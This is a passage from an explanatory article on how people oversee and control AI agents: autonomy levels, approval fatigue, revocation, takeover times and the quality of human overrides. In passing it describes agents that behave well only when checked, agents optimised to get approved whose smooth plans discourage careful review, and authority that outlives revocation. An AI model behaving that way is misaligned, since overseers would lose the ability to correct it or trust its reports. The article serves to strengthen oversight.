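*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) therefore extended the planning to cover what happens after a decision is made. Either the agents or the person can make a decision or transfer it to the other side. If the other side agrees with a decision, the team carries it out. If not, the team can carry it out anyway or spend time trying to resolve the disagreement. The agents object to a human decision when they believe it will substantially worsen the team's result. The designer chooses how the two sides resolve a disagreement, for example by having the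 agents present new information or ask the person to confirm the decision.

Each of these steps takes an uncertain amount of time, and a decision that comes after the deadline is worth nothing. Friday's planner divided time into fixed intervals. Long intervals can make a planner miss the right moment to act, while short ones make the number of states grow quickly. RIAACT instead treats time as continuous and calculates the best action for any number of seconds left. Its agents share one plan and commit to each step as a team, so that the agents for six fire engines don't raise the same objection separately.

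In the main example, a fire threatens up to ten buildings. An agent decision saves six if the person agrees with it and five if not. A human decision saves ten if the agents agree and 7.5 if they object. (The figure of ten comes from the 2009 version. The 2008 paper prints six, which would give the team no reason to resolve the agents' objections.) Resolving a disagreement takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five.

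Under the best plan, the commander keeps a decision as long as more than 3.6 seconds remain. After that, the agents take it back because they can decide faster. If the commander objects to an agent decision, the team should try to resolve the disagreement only if it has at least 14.8 seconds. Resolving one takes nine seconds on average, but the team would be risking five buildings to gain one more, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least five times in six. Reaching that success rate takes about 14 seconds, and the team then needs a moment to carry out the result.

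The 2009 version made it possible to interrupt an attempt to resolve a disagreement. Mirsky and colleagues mention interruptible actions as one of the later extensions of transfer-of-control strategies. A rough calculation shows why interruption is useful. Suppose the agents object to a human commander's decision with 8.7 seconds left, which gives them about a 48% chance of resolving the disagreement in time. If they can't interrupt the attempt, it would save an average of only 0.48 × 10 = 4.8 buildings, so they should accept her decision and save 7.5. If they can stop just before the deadline and carry out her decision anyway, trying would save an average of about 0.48 × 10 + 0.52 × 7.5 = 8.7 buildings.

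Schurr and colleagues tested RIAACT in DEFACTO, a disaster-response simulator, with six fire-engine agents and a simulated human. The human had made a decision, the agents had objected, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires spread out of control. The objection was useful half of the time. The researchers compared RIAACT with always accepting the human's decision and always rejecting it, over 50 runs for each of five distributions of the time that resolution takes:

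| Average time to resolve (standard deviation) | Approximate chance of finishing within 8.7 seconds |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds (1) | Almost 100% |
| 6 seconds (4) | 75% |
| 9 seconds (5) | 48% |
| 12 seconds (6) | 29% |
| 12 seconds (2) | 5% |

The right-hand column follows from the researchers' normal distributions. RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule, and its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. The difference was smallest with the last distribution but still statistically significant (p = 0.016), which is surprising because the team would almost never have resolved the disagreement in time.

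The simulated human let the researchers repeat the test many times, but it behaved as they had programmed it to. A real commander might take longer to respond to an objection under pressure, or start ignoring objections if half of them are mistaken. The results support planning for disagreement when the team knows roughly how long disagreements take to resolve, but they don't show how well people would work with such a system.

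RIAACT also lets the agents delay a person's decision while they object to it. This might help the shop if the supervisor orders a second refund for the same kettle. But if she is trying to stop a transfer, an objection could use up the time she needs. The shop could let the agent question her instructions to pay but require it to immediately obey any instruction to stop.

### Using these strategies with today's agents

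Mirsky and colleagues propose that transfer-of-control strategies could govern when present-day AI agents act, ask for information, seek permission or return control. They add that the models would need to cover permissions, people's availability, uncertain results from tools and whether an action is reversible. Scerri and colleagues had already identified two of these gaps in their own model in 2002. The model treats each decision separately, although a supervisor who receives twenty questions at once will answer each of them more slowly. It also doesn't let the agent decide first and the user reverse the decision later.

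That option can change the answer. In the chat example, the agent could issue store credit immediately, with no wait cost, and let the supervisor replace its decision later. If she has to correct every decision at a cost of €1, each decision is worth €9 if she reaches it in time and the agent's €6 if she doesn't. Acting first then beats the €7.64 from asking and buying time if she reaches more than about 55% of the decisions before the undo window closes and the wrong ones do little harm in the meantime. For a bank transfer, the agent still has to ask and wait.

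None of these strategies changes what the agent may do next time, even if the supervisor has corrected it on every occasion so far.

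## Raising, lowering and revoking an agent's autonomy over time

If the shop's supervisor has approved the same kind of store credit for months, she will probably want the agent to stop asking about it. If she has had to correct the agent every week, she will want it to ask more often. Either change applies to later decisions of that kind, unlike passing control of a single refund. She can choose the agent's level of autonomy by instinct, or the shop can use software that works out a suitable level from her responses.

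### Learning a level from approvals and overrides

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a planning method for robots and vehicles that chooses a level of autonomy along with each action. It has four levels, and the person's possible responses depend on the level:

| Level | In the shop | Responses the system can learn from |
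|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The supervisor issues the credit herself | None |
| 1, verified | The agent proposes a credit and waits | Approval or rejection |
| 2, supervised | The agent issues it while she watches | An override, or no response |
| 3, unsupervised | The agent issues it alone | None |

After each action, the system records her response and updates its estimate of how likely she is to respond that way in similar situations. It then looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost, including both her effort and the cost of the task. Suppose approving a credit takes €2 of her time, watching one takes €0.50, and stepping in takes another €5. Counting only her effort, level 2 is cheaper than level 1 as long as she overrides fewer than 30% of the credits. That threshold is very lenient, so the expected cost also has to include the harm from errors she misses.

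A system that has only worked at level 1 has no data on how often she would override it at level 2 until it tries that level. Basich and colleagues let it try neighbouring levels, favouring those predicted to be more efficient. But it must get her permission before using a level she hasn't yet allowed, which they call gated exploration. They also suggest looser initial limits where failure does little harm. The shop might allow levels 1 and 2 for store credit from the first day, but only levels 0 and 1 for bank transfers.

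This process provably settles on the most efficient level of autonomy in every situation if the system keeps encountering every situation and its estimates converge to the supervisor's real pattern of responses. The supervisor must also respond consistently, in a pattern that eventually stops changing, and be willing to allow each level between the starting one and the most efficient one. The theorem does not limit how long this takes, and much of the practical difficulty is in meeting its conditions.

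The method worked fairly quickly in a simulation of a delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. On its first run along a fixed route, the robot asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By run 150, after about 275 responses, it had stopped asking and did 87.5% of the actions unsupervised, leaving the rest to a person. With random routes, it needed about 450 runs and 375 responses to get close to the best level across the whole campus.

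The most efficient level isn't necessarily safe. Basich and colleagues define competence partly by how the person responds, so the agent is only as competent as the supervisor believes it to be. She can hold it back by rejecting good credits or let it rise by approving bad ones. Level 3 produces no responses, so an agent that starts making mistakes there gets no signal to go back down unless it happens to try a lower level again. The shop would need another source of information, such as a monthly audit.

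### How many clean cases are enough

The shop can also set a threshold for promotion directly. Suppose the supervisor has reviewed n credits and found no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

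Say a review costs €2, an error costs €100, and review catches every error. Review then costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 2%. The supervisor needs about 150 clean cases before the upper bound on the error rate falls to 2% and she can stop reviewing. If an error costs €1,000, the limit is 0.2% and she needs about 1,500. In general, if a review costs c and an error costs L, she needs about 3L/c clean cases.

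At ten credits a week, 1,500 cases would take almost three years. The reviews would cost €3,000, as much as three of the errors they are meant to prevent.

Many good agents would fail this test. An agent with a 1% error rate should be promoted when errors cost €100, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 150 cases without an error. If it makes one error, the supervisor would need about 237 cases in total to reach the same bound, and if it makes two, about 315.

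A shop that only wanted to minimise its average cost could stop reviewing sooner. If it starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 2% after about 50. The other hundred reviews are needed only if the shop wants to be fairly sure that the rate is below 2%.

### What makes a clean record misleading

The calculation assumes that the next credits will resemble the last 150, but supervisors often give an agent the easy cases first. If only 8 of the 150 complaints depended on a photograph of the damage, the agent's error rate on such complaints could still be as high as 31%. The shop therefore needs a separate count for each kind of case, and will have to wait a long time to see enough of the rare ones. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and 150 credits for the same faulty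 batch of kettles are closer to one case than to 150.

A new model can invalidate the record too, since the 150 cases come from an agent the shop no longer uses. The shop can recover some of the evidence by running old complaints through the new model and comparing its decisions with the ones the supervisor approved. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, includes a similar check in its rules. For each class of task, an agent separately earns each of five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. It loses a level automatically if replayed tests or evidence from real use show that its results have worsened, for example after a model upgrade.

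Careless approvals are harder to detect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. If the supervisor caught errors at that rate and nothing else revealed them, 150 straight approvals would be compatible with an agent that is wrong about 15% of the time.

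The 150-case rule would still be right about whether to keep paying for her reviews. When a review catches so few errors, it is worth €2 only if the agent is wrong more than about 15% of the time. The shop could conclude from the record that review, as she practises it, isn't worth the money, but not that the agent is reliable. It might do better to improve the review than to drop it.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, which the software blocks before they can do damage. It also recommends recording how quickly people approve and how often they edit or reject. If approval is only a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the official one.

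An approval rate may also be better evidence about the user than about the agent. *Hedwig* (2026), a coding agent, uses the rate to infer how much autonomy its user wants. After a simulated user had approved 95% of requests, it stopped submitting low-risk plans for approval. Signs of serious risk, such as a change to security-sensitive files, could still trigger a check. This is a reasonable way to learn a user's preference, but the approval rate is weak evidence of reliability. If the rejections were for real errors, a 5% rejection rate is well above the shop's 2% limit.

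Even a record of 10,000 reviewed cases is weak evidence about unreviewed ones if the agent behaves differently under review. This could happen without deceit. At an approval gate, the agent might have to write a justification for each credit, and writing it might expose mistakes that would otherwise go through. An agent that can tell when someone is checking could also behave well only then. The shop would get better evidence by letting the agent issue small, reversible credits alone and then checking a random sample, with no sign to the agent of which ones will be checked.

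### How users raise an agent's autonomy in practice

Most people probably raise an agent's autonomy without any such calculation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models, including in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

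More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

That explanation is plausible, but there are others. A user who approves every action can reject a bad one without interrupting, so the rise in interruptions may partly follow from the change in settings. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with. Many interruptions also have little to do with stopping a dangerous action. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

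Users also let the agent's longest turns run longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it.

The study separately examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's API. Only 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were evenly spread, a task with 100 tool calls would include almost one on average. Waghmare and Sufi's figure of about a fifth was the share of tools, not of tool calls.

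Claude classified these calls, and it couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. It classified 73% of the calls as having a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), an outside study of real coding sessions, found the opposite, with Claude Code asking in 3.0–3.2% of turns and users interrupting in 3.5–5.2%. The studies cover different groups of users and may not count questions in the same way, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

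Since then, Anthropic itself has raised the default level of autonomy. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans run in "auto mode", where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. In Anthropic's experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to the testers. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two harmful commands that auto mode allowed in other tests. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. The user had asked for exactly those commands without knowing their full effects.

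### Why lowering autonomy should be easier than raising it

It takes about 150 cases without an error to show that errors are rarer than 2%, but a much shorter run can show that they are too common. If the true rate were 2%, three or more errors in 20 credits would occur less than 1% of the time, so a supervisor who saw that many would have good reason to step in.

The two mistakes also differ in cost. If the shop keeps reviewing an agent that never errs, it wastes €2 per credit. If it stops reviewing an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, it saves €2 per credit and loses €10. The supervisor can reverse an unnecessary demotion the next morning, but not the bank transfers an over-promoted agent has already sent.

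For these reasons, the shop might let any member of staff require the agent to get approval again, but let only the supervisor remove that requirement. Software can also reduce the agent's autonomy. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Demotion can be too easy, though. Suppose the shop demotes the agent after any error and then requires 150 clean cases in a row before restoring its autonomy. An agent with a 1% error rate would need about 350 reviewed credits on average to regain it, and would then make its next mistake after about 100 unreviewed ones. It would spend almost four-fifths of its time under review, although each review costs twice as much as the average loss it prevents. A better rule might demote the agent immediately after one serious error or after several small ones.

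Demoting an agent partway through a task can also be dangerous. In one of Basich and colleagues' simulations, a car has to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, and it must get permission before it pulls out. Once it is in that lane, the rules don't let it drop to level 1, because stopping there to wait for an answer would be unsafe. The person has to supervise and override if necessary, or take over the driving. Likewise, a shop's agent halfway through a data migration should reach a safe stopping point before it starts waiting for approvals.

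Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, gives a computer-checked proof of a version of this asymmetry for a mathematical model of a supervised team of agents. In the model, autonomy can rise only in a joint step. Every party has to vote for the step, and the result has to match what the supervisor signed and satisfy a fixed safety rule. Between joint steps, the supervisor can withdraw autonomy without any agent's agreement.

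A supervisor can withdraw an agent's permissions only if the supervisor's own voting rule accepts the change. Suppose the supervisor is a program with a rule against changing permissions while a payment is pending, and the agent always has a payment pending. The supervisor could then never withdraw anything. Gopinath includes a checked counterexample with a supervisor that rejects every change. To guarantee revocation, a designer must prove that the voting rule accepts every appropriate withdrawal, or build and verify a separate way to revoke. The theorem also gives no time limit for a withdrawal and covers only actions taken through the modelled protocol.

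Revoking an agent's autonomy doesn't undo what the agent has already done, as Gopinath's example of a shared budget shows. The safety rule lets two agents spend up to 10 units in total, but the supervisor signs only totals of up to 5. The first agent spends 2 with her signature, and the second then receives autonomy and spends 6 alone. The safety rule permits the total of 8, although she would not have signed it. Before granting autonomy, she therefore has to be willing to accept anything the safety rule allows.

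### Authority that lapses when its evidence no longer applies

People usually reduce an agent's autonomy only after something goes wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes reducing an agent's authority as soon as the evidence that justified it stops applying, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Suppose the shop tested its agent on complaints in English and then opens a Polish website. The test results are still valid for English, but they don't justify letting the agent handle Polish complaints on its own.

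In this design, a person sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. The software tracks which evidence is both valid and applicable, works out what that evidence supports, and sets the current limits according to the organisation's policy. The proposal's example is a trading agent that developers have tested under certain market conditions. During a severe disruption, the software could restrict the agent to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. It can later restore the agent's authority, up to the ceiling, without a new decision from the person.

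Each change in authority also advances a version number, called an epoch. If the agent queues an order under epoch 41 and its limits then shrink, the epoch becomes 42. The software that carries out orders rejects the old one, and the agent has to request authorisation again. In a prototype, this worked for orders sent to a simulated broker. The tests covered only trading, and the method can respond only to changes that the software detects, so the agent keeps its old authority if nobody reports the Polish website to the software.

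### What a revocation has to reach

At three o'clock on a Friday, the supervisor withdraws the agent's authority to make bank transfers by cancelling its key to the payment system. That evening, the bank still sends a batch of refunds it accepted at noon. Overnight, a scheduled job retries some failed transfers with a different key. A sub-agent that the main agent started to clear a backlog also keeps paying customers, because it received its own credential on Thursday.

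*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists things that can outlive a stopped agent, including tasks on remote computers and automatic triggers in other services. Even a confirmed cancellation may arrive just after the remote task has finished. The paper therefore proposes treating a revocation as complete only when the old authority can no longer lead to a protected action and the system has accounted for actions that had already passed the point of control.

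One way to approach this standard is to trace everything the agent starts back to a single original grant. Each queued payment, scheduled job and sub-agent's credential carries the grant's epoch number. Revoking the grant advances the number, and every system that can produce an effect refuses anything with the old number. This is more reliable than finding and stopping each task separately, but it works only where those systems check the number. It can't recall an order that an outside company has already accepted, and a sub-agent that also works for another department may still have valid authority from that department.

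Outsiders also need to know about the revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not necessarily its apparent authority. Suppose the shop's agent has ordered from the same courier firm for a year. If the shop revokes the agent's authority without telling the courier, and the courier accepts another order in good faith, the shop may still have to pay. The proposed remedy is to send each revocation automatically to the other companies' systems, which would then refuse the agent's requests. Until those companies have such systems, the shop has to notify its suppliers itself.

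### Delegation that nobody can take back

A delegation can also become irrevocable, even if nobody intends it to. For example, an agent that manages the shop's accounts might also have permission to change who manages them. Gopinath points out that a system can't guarantee that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority if its rules let the agent remove every way of doing so. Dependence on the agent can have a similar effect if staff lose the skills to do the work themselves.

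Irrevocable delegation is hard to justify with the reasoning that supports ordinary promotion. The number of clean cases needed, 3L/c, grows with the possible loss, L. If that loss is a million times the burden of a review, c, the agent needs about three million clean cases. There is no comparable series of independent trials for handing over the government of a country. Keeping the power to revoke also has option value, because people may later learn that the agent is less reliable than they thought or that they want something different from it.

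In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should hand over to superintelligent AI. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He has also said people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

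Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

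Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject.

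The quoted remarks mostly leave open whether people could take authority back, which matters at least as much as how much they hand over. Supporters of a handover compare it to self-driving cars and argue that once the cars are clearly safer, people should drive far less, if at all. That is a good argument for letting the cars drive, but people can accept it and still keep the power to take the cars off the road if a software update makes them dangerous. Amodei's distinction doesn't settle whether people could take authority back either, because after years of relying on AI for a large number of separate tasks, they could find it very hard to take those tasks back.

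Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People might then still have the legal right to revoke an AI system's authority, but not know when to do so or how to manage without the system. One partial safeguard is to make every delegation expire unless people renew it, and to practise running the service without the agent before each renewal. Without this practice, people might renew the delegation as automatically as many users approve permission prompts.

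## How well people use the power to override

To stop a mistaken €80 transfer, the shop's supervisor has to notice it, understand what it will do, judge that it is wrong and act before the money leaves. If she had an 80% chance of completing each step after completing the ones before it, she would stop only about 41% (0.8⁴) of the mistaken transfers. She can also make the opposite mistake and block a refund the agent got right.

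### Approval fatigue

An approval gate sends every transfer to the supervisor, but she can still approve a request without reading it. People who see many similar prompts gradually stop paying attention to them, which researchers call approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

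In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and developers may be more careful with theirs.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that people are careless, and they do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to read than a series of commands, though people may also reject one because they prefer a different approach.

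Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, often because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

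Developers can reduce the number of permission prompts in several ways. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can act freely, cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox protects the user only if its boundaries are correct. An "always allow" button also reduces prompts, but it widens the agent's permissions in ways the user may forget. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompts, an automated reviewer that users may have little control over.

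In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison itself. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the test doesn't show whether people add more when the right answer depends on what they want.

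Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in their work.

### Prompts that don't explain the action

A supervisor who reads every prompt may still not understand what she is approving. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports about files. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Most prompts in commercial products show only a single-line command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

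Sometimes even a full description of an action isn't enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie elsewhere. If the shop's agent asks to make a folder public, the supervisor has to remember that the agent put the customer list there last week. A better prompt would tell her what the folder contains and who would be able to see it.

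Overriding well is harder for someone who has only been watching, because before she can step in she has to reconstruct what has happened so far, which a person doing the work would already know. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

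### Bainbridge's argument about the hard cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why human operators' judgement can get worse as automation improves. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators, who also have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators therefore get the rare, difficult cases but no longer do the everyday work that would keep them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before, although they might seem to need less.

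Suppose the shop's agent settles 95 of every 100 complaints and passes the five strangest to the supervisor. After a year, she may have forgotten what an ordinary broken kettle looks like in a photograph, and so find it harder to recognise a fake. She can still draw on years of earlier experience, but a supervisor hired after the agent arrived may never have learned to handle complaints.

Time pressure makes experience more important. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research showing that people under pressure look at fewer cues, rely more on rules of thumb and tend to stick to their first choice. Experts' rules of thumb can still work well in these conditions. If the supervisor has lost her expertise because of automation, she will miss it most in an emergency. Neerincx and colleagues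 recommend preparing routines and rehearsing them in realistic scenarios, but they base this on earlier research and expert workshops and don't test it.

### How long it takes to take over a car

Researchers have measured the last step, acting in time, most thoroughly in cars that partly drive themselves. They usually put a driver in a simulator, ask her to take over and time her until she steers, brakes or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

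Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were about one second faster on their second takeover, so experiments that repeat the task may underestimate how long an unprepared driver needs. They took 1.35 seconds longer when the study gave them more time, so a slow takeover can be deliberate, with the driver checking the mirrors before acting.

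A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies supports that reading. Sekadakis and Yannis, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Emergencies could cause both the haste and the crashes, so this doesn't prove that haste causes crashes. Both meta-analyses found that an alert makes drivers respond faster, by 64.7% in the newer one. But Zhang and colleagues found faster takeovers in urgent situations, while Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeovers took 36.7% longer when the request was urgent. They may have measured different things, since Zhang and colleagues defined urgency mainly by the time left before a collision.

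Designers can't rely on the average takeover time, because some drivers take much longer than most. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and finds that many researchers give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, which may not be enough. In some of the urgent cases it lists, takeover times have a mean of 3.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.4. If those times follow a lognormal distribution, as response times often do, about 2% of drivers would take more than seven seconds to begin steering or braking.

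Liang and colleagues propose setting the time limit for each takeover separately:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The limits that ten studies recommended give an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds for starting to act, plus an average buffer of 6.00 seconds for completing the manoeuvre safely. Starting to act therefore accounts for less than a third of the recommended time. But a very early request can seem like a false alarm, and the driver may ignore it.

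Drivers also need time to regain control after they take the wheel. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports two simulator experiments in which speed and steering took eight to ten seconds to settle. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) cites on-road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road as they would in normal driving.

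Drivers tend to respond faster on real roads than in simulators, but danger can still increase after they take over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 takeovers in which a car was closing in on the one ahead when its driver assistance switched off. They calculated the time to collision, which is how soon the cars would collide if both kept their speed. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. This doesn't mean that the takeovers made things worse, because drivers often take over when the gap is already shrinking, and brakes need a moment to work. Even so, a safety system should keep monitoring for a collision after the driver takes control.

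The shop's supervisor has more time than a driver, but she also has more to find out. If she stops the agent after it has issued 150 of 400 credits, she has to work out which customers have been paid before she can safely continue.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

An override helps only if the person's decision is better than the one it replaces, so a supervisor who improves a poor agent's decisions can make a good agent's decisions worse. Suppose an agent pays every claim, and 10 out of 100 are false. The supervisor blocks 8 of the false claims, but also 18 of the 90 genuine ones. She is much better than chance at spotting false claims, yet the share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 80%. If 40 of the 100 claims were false and she was equally good at telling them apart, her overrides would raise the share of correct decisions from 60% to 80%.

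Her overrides might still be worth having, because blocking a few expensive errors can make up for many cheap ones. If a genuine claim gains €10 and a false one loses €100, as before, her overrides raise the average value of a claim in the first example from −€1 to €5.20.

The most detailed field evidence comes from bail hearings in a large American city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges could override the recommendation, but the law required them to base their decision on the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime.

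A simple count of misconduct would favour strict judges, because a detained defendant can't miss court. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They still had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, they could do this by comparing strict and lenient judges. Several other estimation methods gave similar results.

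On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and in similar cases, so a court couldn't have identified the good ones from their override rates. Likewise, if the supervisor overrides 5% of refunds, the shop has to look at what happened in those cases to learn whether she is helping.

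Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily help either. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual behaviour.

### When a person knows something the system doesn't

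To find out what made the best judges better, Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the information available to the first. The best judges outperformed this imitation, which suggests that they made good use of other information, such as what they learned in the courtroom. The weaker judges did worse than the imitation, so they would have made better decisions by consistently following their own usual pattern.

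The weaker judges made some systematic mistakes. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example, which is a poor predictor of risk. They also overreacted after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, detaining more low-risk defendants with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, the best judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

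A person's private information can be more useful for some decisions than for others. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides significantly reduced profitability overall. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool has less sales history to learn from when products are newer. If so, the retailer could let merchants override the tool for new parts and restrict overrides for old ones.

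People can also catch errors when they have a separate source of facts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied staff who decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A risk tool was miscalculating some of its scores, partly because it had the wrong figures for families' past contact with child welfare services. The staff could still see the correct history in their own records. They took the scores into account without following them blindly, and their freedom to disagree reduced the effect of the errors. The kettle shop's supervisor lacks this protection if she sees only the agent's summary of a complaint. Giving her the original photographs and the order history would probably help more than asking her to be careful.

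These studies concern tools that produce a score or recommendation, and they predate today's agents. A supervisor may have less private information when an agent can read every order and email. She still knows things it can't look up, such as a promise she made to a customer on the phone. Similarly, Claude Code's users often interrupt it to supply missing context or a correction, but Anthropic's data don't show how often this improved the result.

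### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

In their August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build and deploy agents makes human oversight worse, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument with a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves whatever sounds confident, the developer treats the approval as a sign of good work, and training on such approvals produces agents that are better at getting approved. Those agents might write plans that are smooth and easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

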